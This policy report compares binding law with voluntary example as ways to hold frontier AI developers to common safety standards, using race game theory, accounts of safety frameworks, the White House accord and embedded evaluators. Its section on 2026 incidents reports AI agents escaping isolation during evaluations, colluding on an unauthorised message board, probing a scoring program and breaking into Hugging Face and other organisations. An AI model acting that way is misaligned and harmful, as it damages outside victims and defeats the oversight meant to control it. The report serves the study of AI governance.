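# Binding Law and Voluntary Example: How Western AI Developers Could Be Brought to a Common Standard

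## The companies, the problem they share and the two remedies

Frontier developers are companies that train frontier models, which are artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest current capability. Only a handful of Western companies are frontier developers, and nearly all of them are American. They compete for the same customers, engineers and investors, so a company that holds back a model for safety reasons may lose ground to one that does not. During 2026 legislators, the White House and the companies themselves argued over two remedies. One is a law that puts the same duties on every developer at once. The other is voluntary example, in which a single developer restrains itself and its conduct influences its rivals and, in time, the government.

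### The developers

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are based in San Francisco. Google and Meta are to the south, in Mountain View and Menlo Park, though Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, has its head office in London. Elon Musk started xAI, which makes Grok, in the same part of California. It now belongs to SpaceX, his rocket company in Texas, and appears on official lists sometimes as xAI and sometimes as SpaceX. Mistral AI, in Paris, is the only non-American company on the usual Western list.

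One act of Congress could therefore bind five of these six companies in their home country. Mistral would probably come under it only for its American business. European law also applies to American companies. The European Union's AI Act puts binding obligations on providers of general-purpose models, and an essay at Just Security, a law and policy journal, counts Anthropic's Mythos among the models the Act covers. A standard for Western developers would leave out those in China, and President Donald Trump has used the danger of China catching up as an argument for lighter rules, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek news report.

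It is not always clear which companies belong on the list. Nvidia mainly makes chips, yet it signed the main government accord of 2026. Microsoft did not sign it, but its leaders joined those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in calling for limits on frontier AI, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), which draws on an Axios story.

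Legislators need a more precise test than "at or near the highest capability", and most of them use training computation, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. For a standard language model, the usual estimate is six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) per token (a word or part of a word in the training text). Training a model with one trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³, or roughly 10²⁶ operations, which is the threshold in California's law. A developer can calculate this figure before training starts. Training computation is only a rough proxy for capability, because better methods can produce a more capable model with the same number of operations.

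Some laws also apply a size test. The main duties in the California and New York statutes apply to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, a limit meant to spare small firms. Startups dispute that it does, according to an article at Lawfare.

### Why each company waits for the others

Suppose a developer finishes a model and wants two more months to test it. If it waits alone, a rival may release a comparable model first and take its customers. The public is then hardly safer, because a model of the same power is in use anyway, perhaps with weaker safeguards. If all the developers wait two months, none of them falls behind the others. Several companies have therefore said, in one form or another, that they would take more care if the others did too.

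In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement of 30 November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman acknowledge that caution puts a developer at a competitive disadvantage. They add that a developer does not know what standards its rivals apply. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay published the same day, Anthropic's chief executive calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real" and writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission (Amodei, 2026). He wants pacing, a slower growth in capabilities that gives safety work time to keep up, but thinks that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable.

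Commentators outside the companies describe the same problem. The AI Monitor's *The Voluntary Brake* says a cautious company "can remove itself from the frontier without removing the frontier from the world".

All this testimony comes from interested parties, or from people who take their account as given. A company can use competition as an excuse for what it would have done anyway. David Sacks, a White House adviser, calls Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning that established companies shape the rules to suit themselves, according to AIAIAI.FYI. Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator, also distrusts the industry, but she argues in AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that Congress must pass laws because technology billionaires cannot police themselves. The financial incentive, at least, is clear. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when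 it listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), so public shareholders now share the loss when it gives up revenue.

### Four kinds of instrument

The weakest of the available instruments is a company's own policy, usually a safety framework. This is a published document in which a developer names the dangers it tests for, such as help with biological weapons, and sets out what it will do if it finds them. The policy binds only the company that wrote it, and that company checks its own compliance unless it invites an independent evaluator to examine its models and safeguards. A breach may damage the company's reputation and disappoint some staff, but no court or agency can enforce the promise itself, and the company can rewrite the document whenever it likes. Gallagher argues in *AI companies are testing the limits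 of their own safety commitments* that such promises predictably weaken as the commercial stakes rise, even where nobody is negligent.

In November 2026, Anthropic showed unilateral restraint on a large scale. It paused the general release of new frontier models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It also delayed pre-training its next flagship model, the longest and most expensive stage of development, from November to January. Smaller research runs continued. UA.News reports that Amodei warned the delay could grow if security had not improved enough by January.

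Six weeks is a real sacrifice in this industry, but Anthropic wants the law to require more than it does voluntarily. Amodei wants Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to help build later ones, whereas Anthropic's own trial of the idea will last 14 days, according to InfoCom. This difference is to be expected if competition works as he describes, because a voluntary wait delays only Anthropic, while a legal one would delay every developer.

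In a joint pledge, several developers promise the same conduct, so each can point to the others when its investors ask why it is waiting. The pledge binds whoever joins. Members have to monitor one another with little view into one another's laboratories, and if one cheats, the rest can protest or give up the pledge too. Often the companies make matching announcements without a common text. After Amodei's first essay on pacing, in September 2026, Altman promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators, as the news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Embedded evaluators are independent evaluators with standing, employee-like access inside a developer. Rivals that go further and agree to slow down together may also face problems under competition law.

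In an accord, the government brings the companies together and lends its authority to their promise. The main example is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that Trump and executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes four layers of controls and audits. Each company monitors its models during training and deployment. An internal team makes sure the monitoring works, and an external auditor or evaluator independently assesses whether it does. A committee of the board receives the reports and must make sure the company fixes any faults.

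The accord covers only its six signatories, which leaves out Mistral and Microsoft. It provides for outside checks, but not for a common government-appointed auditor or a single method of testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* observes, so each company could in principle pass a different test. Trump described the accord as "morally binding", but it creates no new legal duty, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The promises were given dates on 3 December, when officials met the signatories. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company is to hire its external auditor by 31 December 2026 and will aim to have its board committee review compliance by 31 January 2027.

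A government can give a voluntary arrangement more force than its text suggests. In June 2026 Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for officials to examine frontier models before public release, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed it, according to Fortune (2026). By December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) were writing in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a Senate bill to license frontier models would in effect formalise what the administration was already doing.

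A statute binds every company within its scope, including those that never agreed to anything. Depending on the law, a regulator, an attorney general or a licensed auditor checks compliance, and a breach can bring a fine, a lawsuit or an order to stop. American states have gone first. Tam's survey of the new rules, *United States*, begins with California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, which came into force in January 2026. It requires the larger companies to report any critical incident and to publish their safety frameworks, which was previously voluntary, though they may still decide much of what the frameworks contain. New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, and Connecticut has a narrower law on internal risk reporting and whistleblower protection.

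No comparable federal statute exists, but several bills would create one, including the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a House bill to regulate frontier developers. Any such law has to settle whether it displaces state rules, which lawyers call preemption. Congress could set a ceiling that states may not exceed or a floor that leaves stricter state rules in force. Amodei asks for a floor. Hashim and colleagues found that none of the three main bills under consideration in early December would override stronger state laws, though AP reported that week that lawmakers as a whole had not agreed on whether federal law should do so.

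### The incidents of 2026

For years, the case for any of these instruments rested mainly on harms people expected from future systems. In 2026, developers' own agents got into other organisations' computers. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps using software tools, for instance by writing and running code.

The largest case took place between 11 and 13 July, while OpenAI was evaluating how well its agents could hack. The agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not establish until 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, then investigated and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and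 collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that should have been working in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack. METR thought the main purpose was to learn how the evaluation's scoring program worked, more than to steal the answers.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its own models had entered the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured cyber tests, with the earliest breach in April. A malicious software package from one of these models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems after appearing on PyPI, a public library of Python code, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Mascellino reports that Anthropic had four such cases by the end of September. In Australia, a developer's agent reached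 the online portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, without authorisation.

The known damage at Hugging Face and in Anthropic's cases falls far short of catastrophic risk, which the American bills define as a foreseeable risk of mass casualties or very large damage. But the victims were outsiders with no say in the developers' precautions. The agents were being tested, so a rule that applied only to the sale of a model would not have covered them. Amodei's proposal therefore covers training and use inside the company as well as release.

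Both remedies soon extended to hacking by AI systems. The signatories of the White House accord promised to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Members of both parties in Congress proposed making the developers and operators of agents liable for hacking. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects the recent breaches to push cybersecurity up the legislative agenda.

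That agenda now belongs largely to the Democrats, who won majorities in both chambers in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Trump, who can veto what they pass, prefers what he calls self-policing. Amodei regards voluntary steps as a beginning and wants Congress to make them mandatory for everyone. The accord leaves room for this in the line "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". But the accord could also make a law less likely, if legislators conclude that the companies are already dealing with the problem. The dispute is therefore over whether a binding law or a voluntary example does more to change how developers behave, and whether the example hastens the law or helps to delay it.

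## When example is enough and when only a penalty works: the theory of the race

Whether a careful developer can get its rivals to follow its example depends on what they gain by hurrying. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, gives the exact condition. In the simplest game, two labs each choose between taking longer to test and secure an AI model (care) and releasing it sooner with weaker safeguards (haste).

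### Two labs and one changed number

Suppose two labs each get 3 if both are careful and 1 if both are hasty. If only one is hasty, it takes most of the market and gets 4, while the careful lab gets 0. The units are arbitrary, and the numbers reflect everything a lab cares about, including its reputation and the chance that an accident ruins it.

| | Lab B is careful | Lab B is hasty |
|---|---|---|
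| Lab A is careful | A earns 3, B earns 3 | A earns 0, B earns 4 |
| Lab A is hasty | A earns 4, B earns 0 | A earns 1, B earns 1 |

If Lab A expects Lab B to be careful, A earns 4 by hurrying and 3 by being careful. If A expects B to hurry, A earns 1 by hurrying and 0 by being careful. A earns more by hurrying in both cases, and so does B, so both labs hurry and earn 1 each when they could have earned 3 each if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Setting an example does not help here. If A publicly commits to being careful, B still hurries because it earns 4 instead of 3, and A gets 0, less than it would have earned by hurrying too.

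Suppose customers, staff or investors punish a lab that hurries while its rival takes care. Some customers switch and some engineers resign, so the hasty lab earns 2.5 instead of 4. A lab whose rival takes care now does better by taking care too, since that earns it 3, but a lab whose rival hurries still does better by hurrying. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, and it has two stable outcomes, one in which both labs take care and one in which both hurry.

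Which outcome the labs reach depends on what they expect of each other. If A thinks B will be careful with probability q, A gets an average of 3q by being careful and 2.5q + (1 − q) by hurrying, so care is better only when q is above two-thirds. A lab that thinks its rival is only 50% likely to be careful will hurry, even though it would prefer that both were careful. A visible first move removes this doubt. Once B sees that A has committed to care, B gets 3 by being careful and 2.5 by hurrying, so it follows. A can foresee this and safely move first.

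Setting an example can therefore work when a lab earns less by rushing alone than by joining a careful rival. With these numbers, outside pressure has to lower the payoff from rushing alone by more than 1. The first mover's commitment also has to be hard to reverse, because a lab that copies a careful rival earns 0 if the rival then speeds up.

### What sets the payoffs

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, worked out the general version of this table while all three were at OpenAI. They identify five things that make a company likelier to choose care:

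- It has more trust that the other company will do the same.
- It gains more when both are careful.
- It loses less if it turns out to be the only careful one.
- It gains less from being the only hasty one.
- It suffers more when both are hasty.

A public example works mainly on trust. Angry customers reduce the gain from lone haste, and so do fines and lawsuits.

The paper gives several reasons to doubt that market pressure alone is strong enough in AI. Buyers cannot easily judge how safe a complex model is, and the company that built it may not know either. Much of the harm falls on people who never bought the product, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A very large accident could also cost more than the company can pay, so the threat of a lawsuit deters it less. Drug companies also gain by being first to market, yet Askell and colleagues see no comparable race to the bottom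 in that industry. Their most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and customers already make drug companies bear more of the cost of unsafe products.

The paper also concedes that being first may be worth less than people assume. Late entrants can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and in some industries they do better than the pioneer. If that holds for AI, the 4 in the table is too high and care is easier to sustain. The paper says it analyzes the more pessimistic case.

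### A fine, and whom it covers

A law can change the payoffs even if customers do not. If a regulator in the original prisoner's dilemma fines a hasty lab an amount F with probability p, haste costs an average of pF. Against a careful rival, a hasty lab earns 4 − pF and a careful lab earns 3. Against a hasty rival, a hasty lab earns 1 − pF and a careful lab earns 0. A careful lab earns more in both cases when pF is greater than 1.

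If the regulator catches one hasty lab in four, p is 0.25 and the fine has to exceed 4, the most a lab can earn from haste. With better inspection, a smaller fine is enough. At p = 0.5, it only has to exceed 2. A fixed fine deters less as the prize grows. If a lab could earn 8 by being the only hasty one, a fine imposed one time in four would have to exceed 20.

A fine also works when both labs are hasty. Customers can punish a hasty lab only by switching to a careful one, so market pressure alone may leave both labs as they are. The fine applies to each lab whatever its rival does, and neither lab needs to trust the other.

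This advantage disappears if the law binds only one of them. Suppose Lab A faces a fine of 6 with probability 0.25, an average penalty of 1.5, while Lab B faces none. A now prefers to take care whatever B does. B still hurries, because when A takes care, B earns 4 by hurrying and 3 by taking care. A earns 0, the same as if it had set an example that nobody followed, and the public still faces the risk from a hasty lab. Compared with having no law, A loses 1 and B gains 3.

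Partial coverage does less damage in the stag hunt, where the lone hasty lab earns 2.5. B sees that the law requires A to take care, so B chooses to take care too. A law that binds only some competitors can therefore have the same effect as a credible first move, but only where such a move would have succeeded without the law.

### Repeated choices and hidden progress

Real labs release one model after another, so they can reward or punish each other's earlier conduct. Suppose each lab in the prisoner's dilemma takes care until the other hurries, and then hurries in every later round. A lab that hurries first gains 1 immediately, since it gets 4 instead of 3, but loses 2 in every later round, when it gets 1 instead of 3. If a lab values each round at a fraction δ of the one before, it has no reason to hurry first as long as δ is at least one-third. No law is necessary, provided that each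 lab quickly notices when the other hurries and expects the contest to continue. Askell and colleagues warn that very rapid progress could make the race more like a single round, leaving little time to retaliate.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government. Each firm chooses its speed of development at every moment, from 0 (a full stop) to 1 (a full race). Safety research advances at a steady speed g, slower than a full race. When the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible, and the risk rises or stays the same as the gap widens. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's.

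The result depends on the effective hazard, a single disaster rate that summarises how dangerous it is to race from the point where capability and safety are level. When the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing can be sustained but lasting restraint cannot. Above (1 − g)α, constant racing by both firms is no longer stable, because a leader would gain from a brief slowdown even if its rival never slowed. Between these limits, either racing or restraint can be sustained. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1.

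The middle range resembles a stag hunt. In one worked case, the effective hazard is 0.9 and one firm has a small lead. If the leader slows down while its rival races regardless, it earns 0.3396 per unit of its starting profit, slightly less than the 0.3448 it would earn by racing at once. If the rival is willing to slow down too, the leader's slowdown leads to a permanently safe pace.

Below the lower limit the situation is worse than a prisoner's dilemma, because both firms earn more by racing together than by slowing down together. They have no common interest in slowing down, so one firm's example would not move the other. Since the firms count only their own lost profits, a danger can be serious for the public and still be too small to slow them without an outside penalty.

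Restraint is also harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress. Fudenberg and Koh let each firm keep a new model secret for a fixed time before release. In the middle range, restraint survives only if this delay is short enough, because a longer delay lets a firm that cheats build a bigger lead before the other can react. This supports the case for evaluators with access to unreleased models, at least if rivals learn what the evaluators find.

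An older paper, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), reaches the opposite conclusion about information. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly drawn level of ability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, ability minus safety, wins the race. The winner's system works with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. Enmity, also between 0 and 1, measures how much a team minds a rival's success. At 0 the team does not care who wins, and at 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

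The table below applies their formulas with enmity at 1 and ability drawn evenly between 0 and 2. It gives the probability of disaster.

| | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In every version of the model, the race is safest when teams know nothing about capabilities. A leading team that knows a rival is close behind cuts its safety to stay ahead, whereas a team that knows nothing has no reason to expect a close race. But these teams choose their level of safety only once. Fudenberg and Koh's model is a better fit for companies that release new AI models every few months, because its firms keep choosing and can respond to what they learn about a rival. Publishing capabilities could still do harm if labs can respond to one another only by hurrying.

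### More labs and partial restraint

Extra competitors usually make the race more dangerous. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, they always increase the risk if teams know nothing about anyone's ability, including their own, or know every team's ability. They can reduce the risk if each team knows only its own ability and ability matters much more than risk-taking. Only weak teams then cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more competitors.

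Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, builds a numerical model of a race among three labs. The race begins when AI can automate the engineering of machine-learning systems and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides what share of its computing power to use to make its models more capable. A lab that reaches the end early is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any one lab destroys the future value of all three.

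Gan asks how much one more month of delay must reduce the danger before a lab will accept it. Under a common rule, the only loss is from waiting longer for the profits. He sets this at 0.25% a month, so the danger must fall by at least that much. A lab that decides for itself counts only a third of the danger it creates, because the rest falls on its two rivals, so its requirement rises to 0.75%. The fear of losing the prize adds 7.5 percentage points. A racing lab therefore demands a reduction of about 8.3% a month, 33 times what the common rule requires.

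The three labs race through the period in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the best common rule, they take 69 months and the chance falls to about 6%. If one lab alone adopts the pace of the common rule, the others cut capability research from 50% to 35% of their computing power, and the risk falls to 57%. One lab's restraint thus achieves 27% of the common rule's reduction in risk. If the common rule could delay the end of the period by no more than 12 months, it would still reduce the risk to 47%.

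A smaller step by one lab might have no effect on its rivals or even make them speed up, depending on how large the prize is compared with what the losers keep. Here too, more labs raise the chance of catastrophe, from 53% with two labs to 81% with four or five.

These figures describe a hypothetical scenario. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10%. He also sets the strength of the contest so that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, which means the model assumes a fast race from the start. At a starting risk of 25%, the common rule still cuts the chance of catastrophe to 3.8%, but the gap between a racing lab's requirement and the rule's shrinks from a factor of 33 to about 7.

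Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed would not hold because each lab would gain by breaking it. But the labs in his model choose one fixed share for the whole race, so they cannot retaliate against a lab that cheats, and retaliation sustains restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Gan's estimate is more useful as a measure of what one lab achieves if its rivals respond only to the immediate change in their odds.

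He also applies the model to the White House accord, whose audits may increase safety work but do not limit speed. If every lab raised the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 5% to 25%, the risk would fall from 75% to 54%. Safer labs would race faster, which would offset part of the benefit.

### Pledges with a penalty for breach

A voluntary promise and a penalty can also work together. In the original prisoner's dilemma, the labs could be offered an agreement that takes effect only if both sign and that carries an average penalty above 1 for breaking it. A lab that signs earns 3 if the other also signs and 1 if the other doesn't, while a lab that refuses earns 1 either way. Signing therefore carries no risk, so nobody has to force the labs to join.

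In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) study such pledges in an evolutionary model, where players copy the strategies that have earned others the most. Safe development costs money and proceeds at speed 1. Unsafe development is faster and costs nothing extra, but with some probability a disaster wipes out everything the player has gained.

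When unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast, the players as a group do better by developing safely once the probability of disaster exceeds one-third. But players who copy the most successful strategy end up developing safely only when the probability is above about 78%. Between those two probabilities, they need outside help. Below one-third, the group gains more from taking the risk, so a regulator that punished all unsafe development would reduce the group's total gains, which Han and colleagues call over-regulation. Over-regulation is hard to avoid because a regulator rarely knows the true risk of a new technology in advance.

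One proposed remedy is to let players choose whether to pledge safety, and to punish only those who pledge and then break the pledge. At low risk, most players decline to pledge and develop quickly. At intermediate risk, the most successful strategy is to pledge, keep the pledge when the other player pledges too, and punish a partner who cheats. At high risk, most players develop safely without any pledge. An outside institution can impose the punishment with similar results. If punishing does much harm to the punisher and little to the offender, some players start making promises they do not intend to keep.

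This supports voluntary commitments, but with qualifications. A company's own safety framework lacks the penalty on which the result depends. The successful players in the model also develop unsafely whenever the other side refuses to pledge, so holding out brings no advantage. A lab that is careful out of conviction cannot easily threaten to do the same. The warning about over-regulation is based only on the racers' own gains and losses. Because a disaster in the model harms nobody outside the race, the one-third boundary is of little use for judging risks of mass casualties.

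Anthropic has made a conditional offer of this kind. The legal analysis *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes the company as expecting to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Rivals cannot exploit such an offer, because Anthropic gives up nothing until they act. For the same reason, it does not set much of an example, and if every lab makes the same offer and waits for the others, none of them slows down.

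### Unequal leads and sincere beliefs

Most of these models simplify the race in ways that affect the choice between example and law. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models the race between the United States and China, acknowledges that it assumes two identical players when there may be many. In the stag hunt, a lab needed to be more than two-thirds sure that its rival would be careful. If it has four rivals and a single hasty one can spoil the outcome, it needs to be that sure of all four together. If each has an independent 90% chance of being careful, the chance that all four are careful is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, just below two-thirds. A group can therefore fail to cooperate even though every member is probably willing.

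*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extends an experimental race game to more than two companies and compares language models with human players. But each company's unsafe choices risk only its own winnings, so the game leaves out the shared danger that makes the frontier race a public concern.

A company's position in the race also matters. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), human players responded to their opponent's earlier choices, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. The first finding favours setting an example, since one company's care may encourage another's. The second suggests that the companies furthest behind will be the hardest to persuade. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader must let the follower catch up before the two can slow down together, and if safety research is already too far behind, the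 leader prefers to keep racing.

Labs may also disagree about the danger. A lab that thinks the risk is exaggerated values speed more, so it may face a prisoner's dilemma where its more worried rival sees a stag hunt. In that case, the sceptic takes advantage of the worried lab's example instead of following it. A fine can influence the sceptic too, because it costs the same whatever a company believes about AI, though legislators must first agree that the danger justifies it.

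A lab may also race because it sincerely believes in its own good conduct. Felstead points out that each lab may think itself more careful than its competitors and conclude that it should keep going, and such a lab hurries to keep the technology out of less careful hands. Suppose that, in the stag hunt, this belief adds 1 to a lab's payoff when it is ahead and subtracts 1 when its rival is ahead. Lone haste is then worth 3.5 instead of 2.5, which is more than the 3 from shared care, so the first mover's example no longer works. A careful lab that falls behind now gets −1. For care to be the better choice whatever the rival does, the average fine has to exceed 2, twice the earlier figure.

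In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, enmity has much the same effect, because a team that fears a rival's success accepts more risk to prevent it. They treat enmity as fixed, but suggest that shared research and joint projects could reduce it. When a team fears a rival's success because it believes the rival is careless, an independent evaluator could also reduce enmity by showing that the rival's safeguards are as good as the team's own.

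## How one developer's practice spreads to its rivals

Amodei uses the term "Race to the Top" for the process by which one careful company changes the others. In the stag hunt, an example worked only because something penalized hurrying while a rival took care. The race to the top explains where that penalty comes from. A developer adopts a practice, such as letting outsiders examine its models. A group that every developer wants to please, such as job candidates, rewards that developer. Its rivals notice that they are losing candidates and adopt the practice too.

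This process fails if the audience cannot tell a good version of the practice from a poor one, because rivals then need to copy only the visible part. The reward also fades as the practice spreads, because once every developer has adopted it, it no longer gives engineers a reason to prefer the company that had it first. The practice then survives because no company wants to be the only one to drop it, but this holds only if someone would notice.

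### Who rewards the careful company

Amodei's main evidence comes from recruiting. He writes that Anthropic has hired thousands of people, many of whom came because the company was known for some responsible practice. When such candidates accept, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this practice was the reason. He says that once a few candidates have done so, the other companies almost always take much more interest in it. This is plausible, since experienced AI researchers are scarce and a rival hears the reason directly from somebody it wanted to hire. But Amodei names neither the practices nor the rivals, so outsiders cannot check his account.

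Zvi Mowshowitz, who covers AI in the newsletter thezvi, likes the idea but suspects that some candidates praise the practice to fit in at Anthropic. Rivals would then overestimate how much recruits care about it. A practice could spread quickly for this reason, and lose support just as quickly if rivals asked their own applicants about it.

Amodei says that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Askell and colleagues noted, however, that customers cannot easily judge a model's safety. Reporters can more easily compare a company's conduct with its words. After OpenAI announced its outside assessors in November 2026, Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) compared the terms with what Altman had promised in September. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) Altman had made that promise to match a rival, and his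 critics could then hold him to it.

The evidence on investors is thin. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* (2026) reports that Satya Nadella, chief executive of Microsoft, a large shareholder in OpenAI, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against leaving oversight to a handful of bodies. Anthropic let METR study its internal data while it was preparing to list on the stock market. Shortly before the listing, METR reported that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Investors then bought the shares, perhaps because of the openness or the speed, or for other reasons.

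Researchers at rival companies watch one another closely. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4 without a system card, the document in which a developer reports how it tested a model for dangers. Al-Sibai's *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified* reports that Boaz Barak of OpenAI and Samuel Marks of Anthropic criticised xAI in public. Barak wrote that he had been reluctant to comment on a competitor. An adviser to xAI replied that the company had tested for dangerous capabilities, but gave no results. xAI published a card in August, though nothing public shows whether the criticism prompted it.

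Staff can also hold their own employer to a promise. Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher whom OpenAI recently dismissed, recalls seeing outside auditors negotiate with the company for small improvements in access. He asked his colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes him and two other dismissed researchers who share his view. OpenAI says it dismissed them for improperly sharing information during an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not that charge has merit, the dismissals may make other employees slower to talk to evaluators.

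### Safety frameworks, 2023 to 2025

In March 2023 Anthropic announced that it would commit to developing models beyond a certain capability only if it could meet matching safety standards. It published the commitment that September as its Responsible Scaling Policy, which borrowed the idea of biosafety levels, the rules for how securely biologists must contain each class of pathogen. More dangerous models required stronger protection against theft and misuse, and Anthropic would pause if that protection was not ready.

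OpenAI followed in December 2023 with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind in May 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework. The table compares the first version of each. All three developers used effective computation, which is training computation adjusted for better training methods, to decide when to repeat their tests.

| | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023 | Google DeepMind, May 2024 |
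|---|---|---|---|
| Scale of danger | Safety levels for the model as a whole | Four grades, from low to critical, in each of four areas | Critical capability levels in each of four areas |
| Growth in effective computation before new tests | 4 times | 2 times | 6 times |
| If safeguards fall short | Pause until they are ready | No release above "medium" risk and no further development above "high" | Pause, or take other steps such as more precise tests |

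Both rivals adopted the central idea of deciding in advance which capabilities in a model would require stronger safeguards. OpenAI's version was stricter than Anthropic's in calling for more frequent tests. Google DeepMind's was looser, since it called for the least frequent tests and did not specify which safeguards each capability would require. Google DeepMind also described it as exploratory and aimed to put it into practice by early 2025.

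Governments then took the idea to companies that had shown less interest. At a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, sixteen companies, including Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a framework setting thresholds for intolerable risk before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds. By the end of 2025 about a dozen companies had published a framework, enough for METR to maintain a comparison of their common elements.

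The shared text was weaker than the best of the originals. It let each company choose its own thresholds, didn't set how often companies had to test, and didn't require any outside body to agree that a model was safe. The signatories did promise to be open about what their models could do and how they had assessed the risks. But xAI had been a signatory for fourteen months when it released Grok 4 without a safety report, as Fortune's *xAI's newest model, Grok 4, is missing a key safety report* observed.

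Rivals can also copy each other's weaker safeguards. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its own framework also loosened its promise to pause. A clause like OpenAI's makes a company's standard depend partly on its least careful competitor.

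### Embedded evaluators, September to December 2026

The second practice spread faster, at least in words. On 12 September 2026 Amodei called on all frontier developers to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Engadget's *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations*), and committed Anthropic to doing so. The evaluators would check whether a company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and assess whether its models behaved as intended. Altman promised the same for OpenAI that day.

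Six days later, news broke of a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, which some reports described as a billion-dollar effort. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) confirms the partnership but says only that Anthropic and Accenture each "expect to invest" at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for embedded evaluation. Many details of how the partnership will operate remain undecided. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes trying to make models misbehave and testing their safeguards.

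Anthropic is paying Accenture directly for now, AFP reports, although the company thinks the money should eventually come from governments or a common pool. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter asking that evaluators have no other significant business with the developers they examine. Accenture would struggle to meet that condition because it had already agreed in December 2025 to help bring Claude to its corporate clients.

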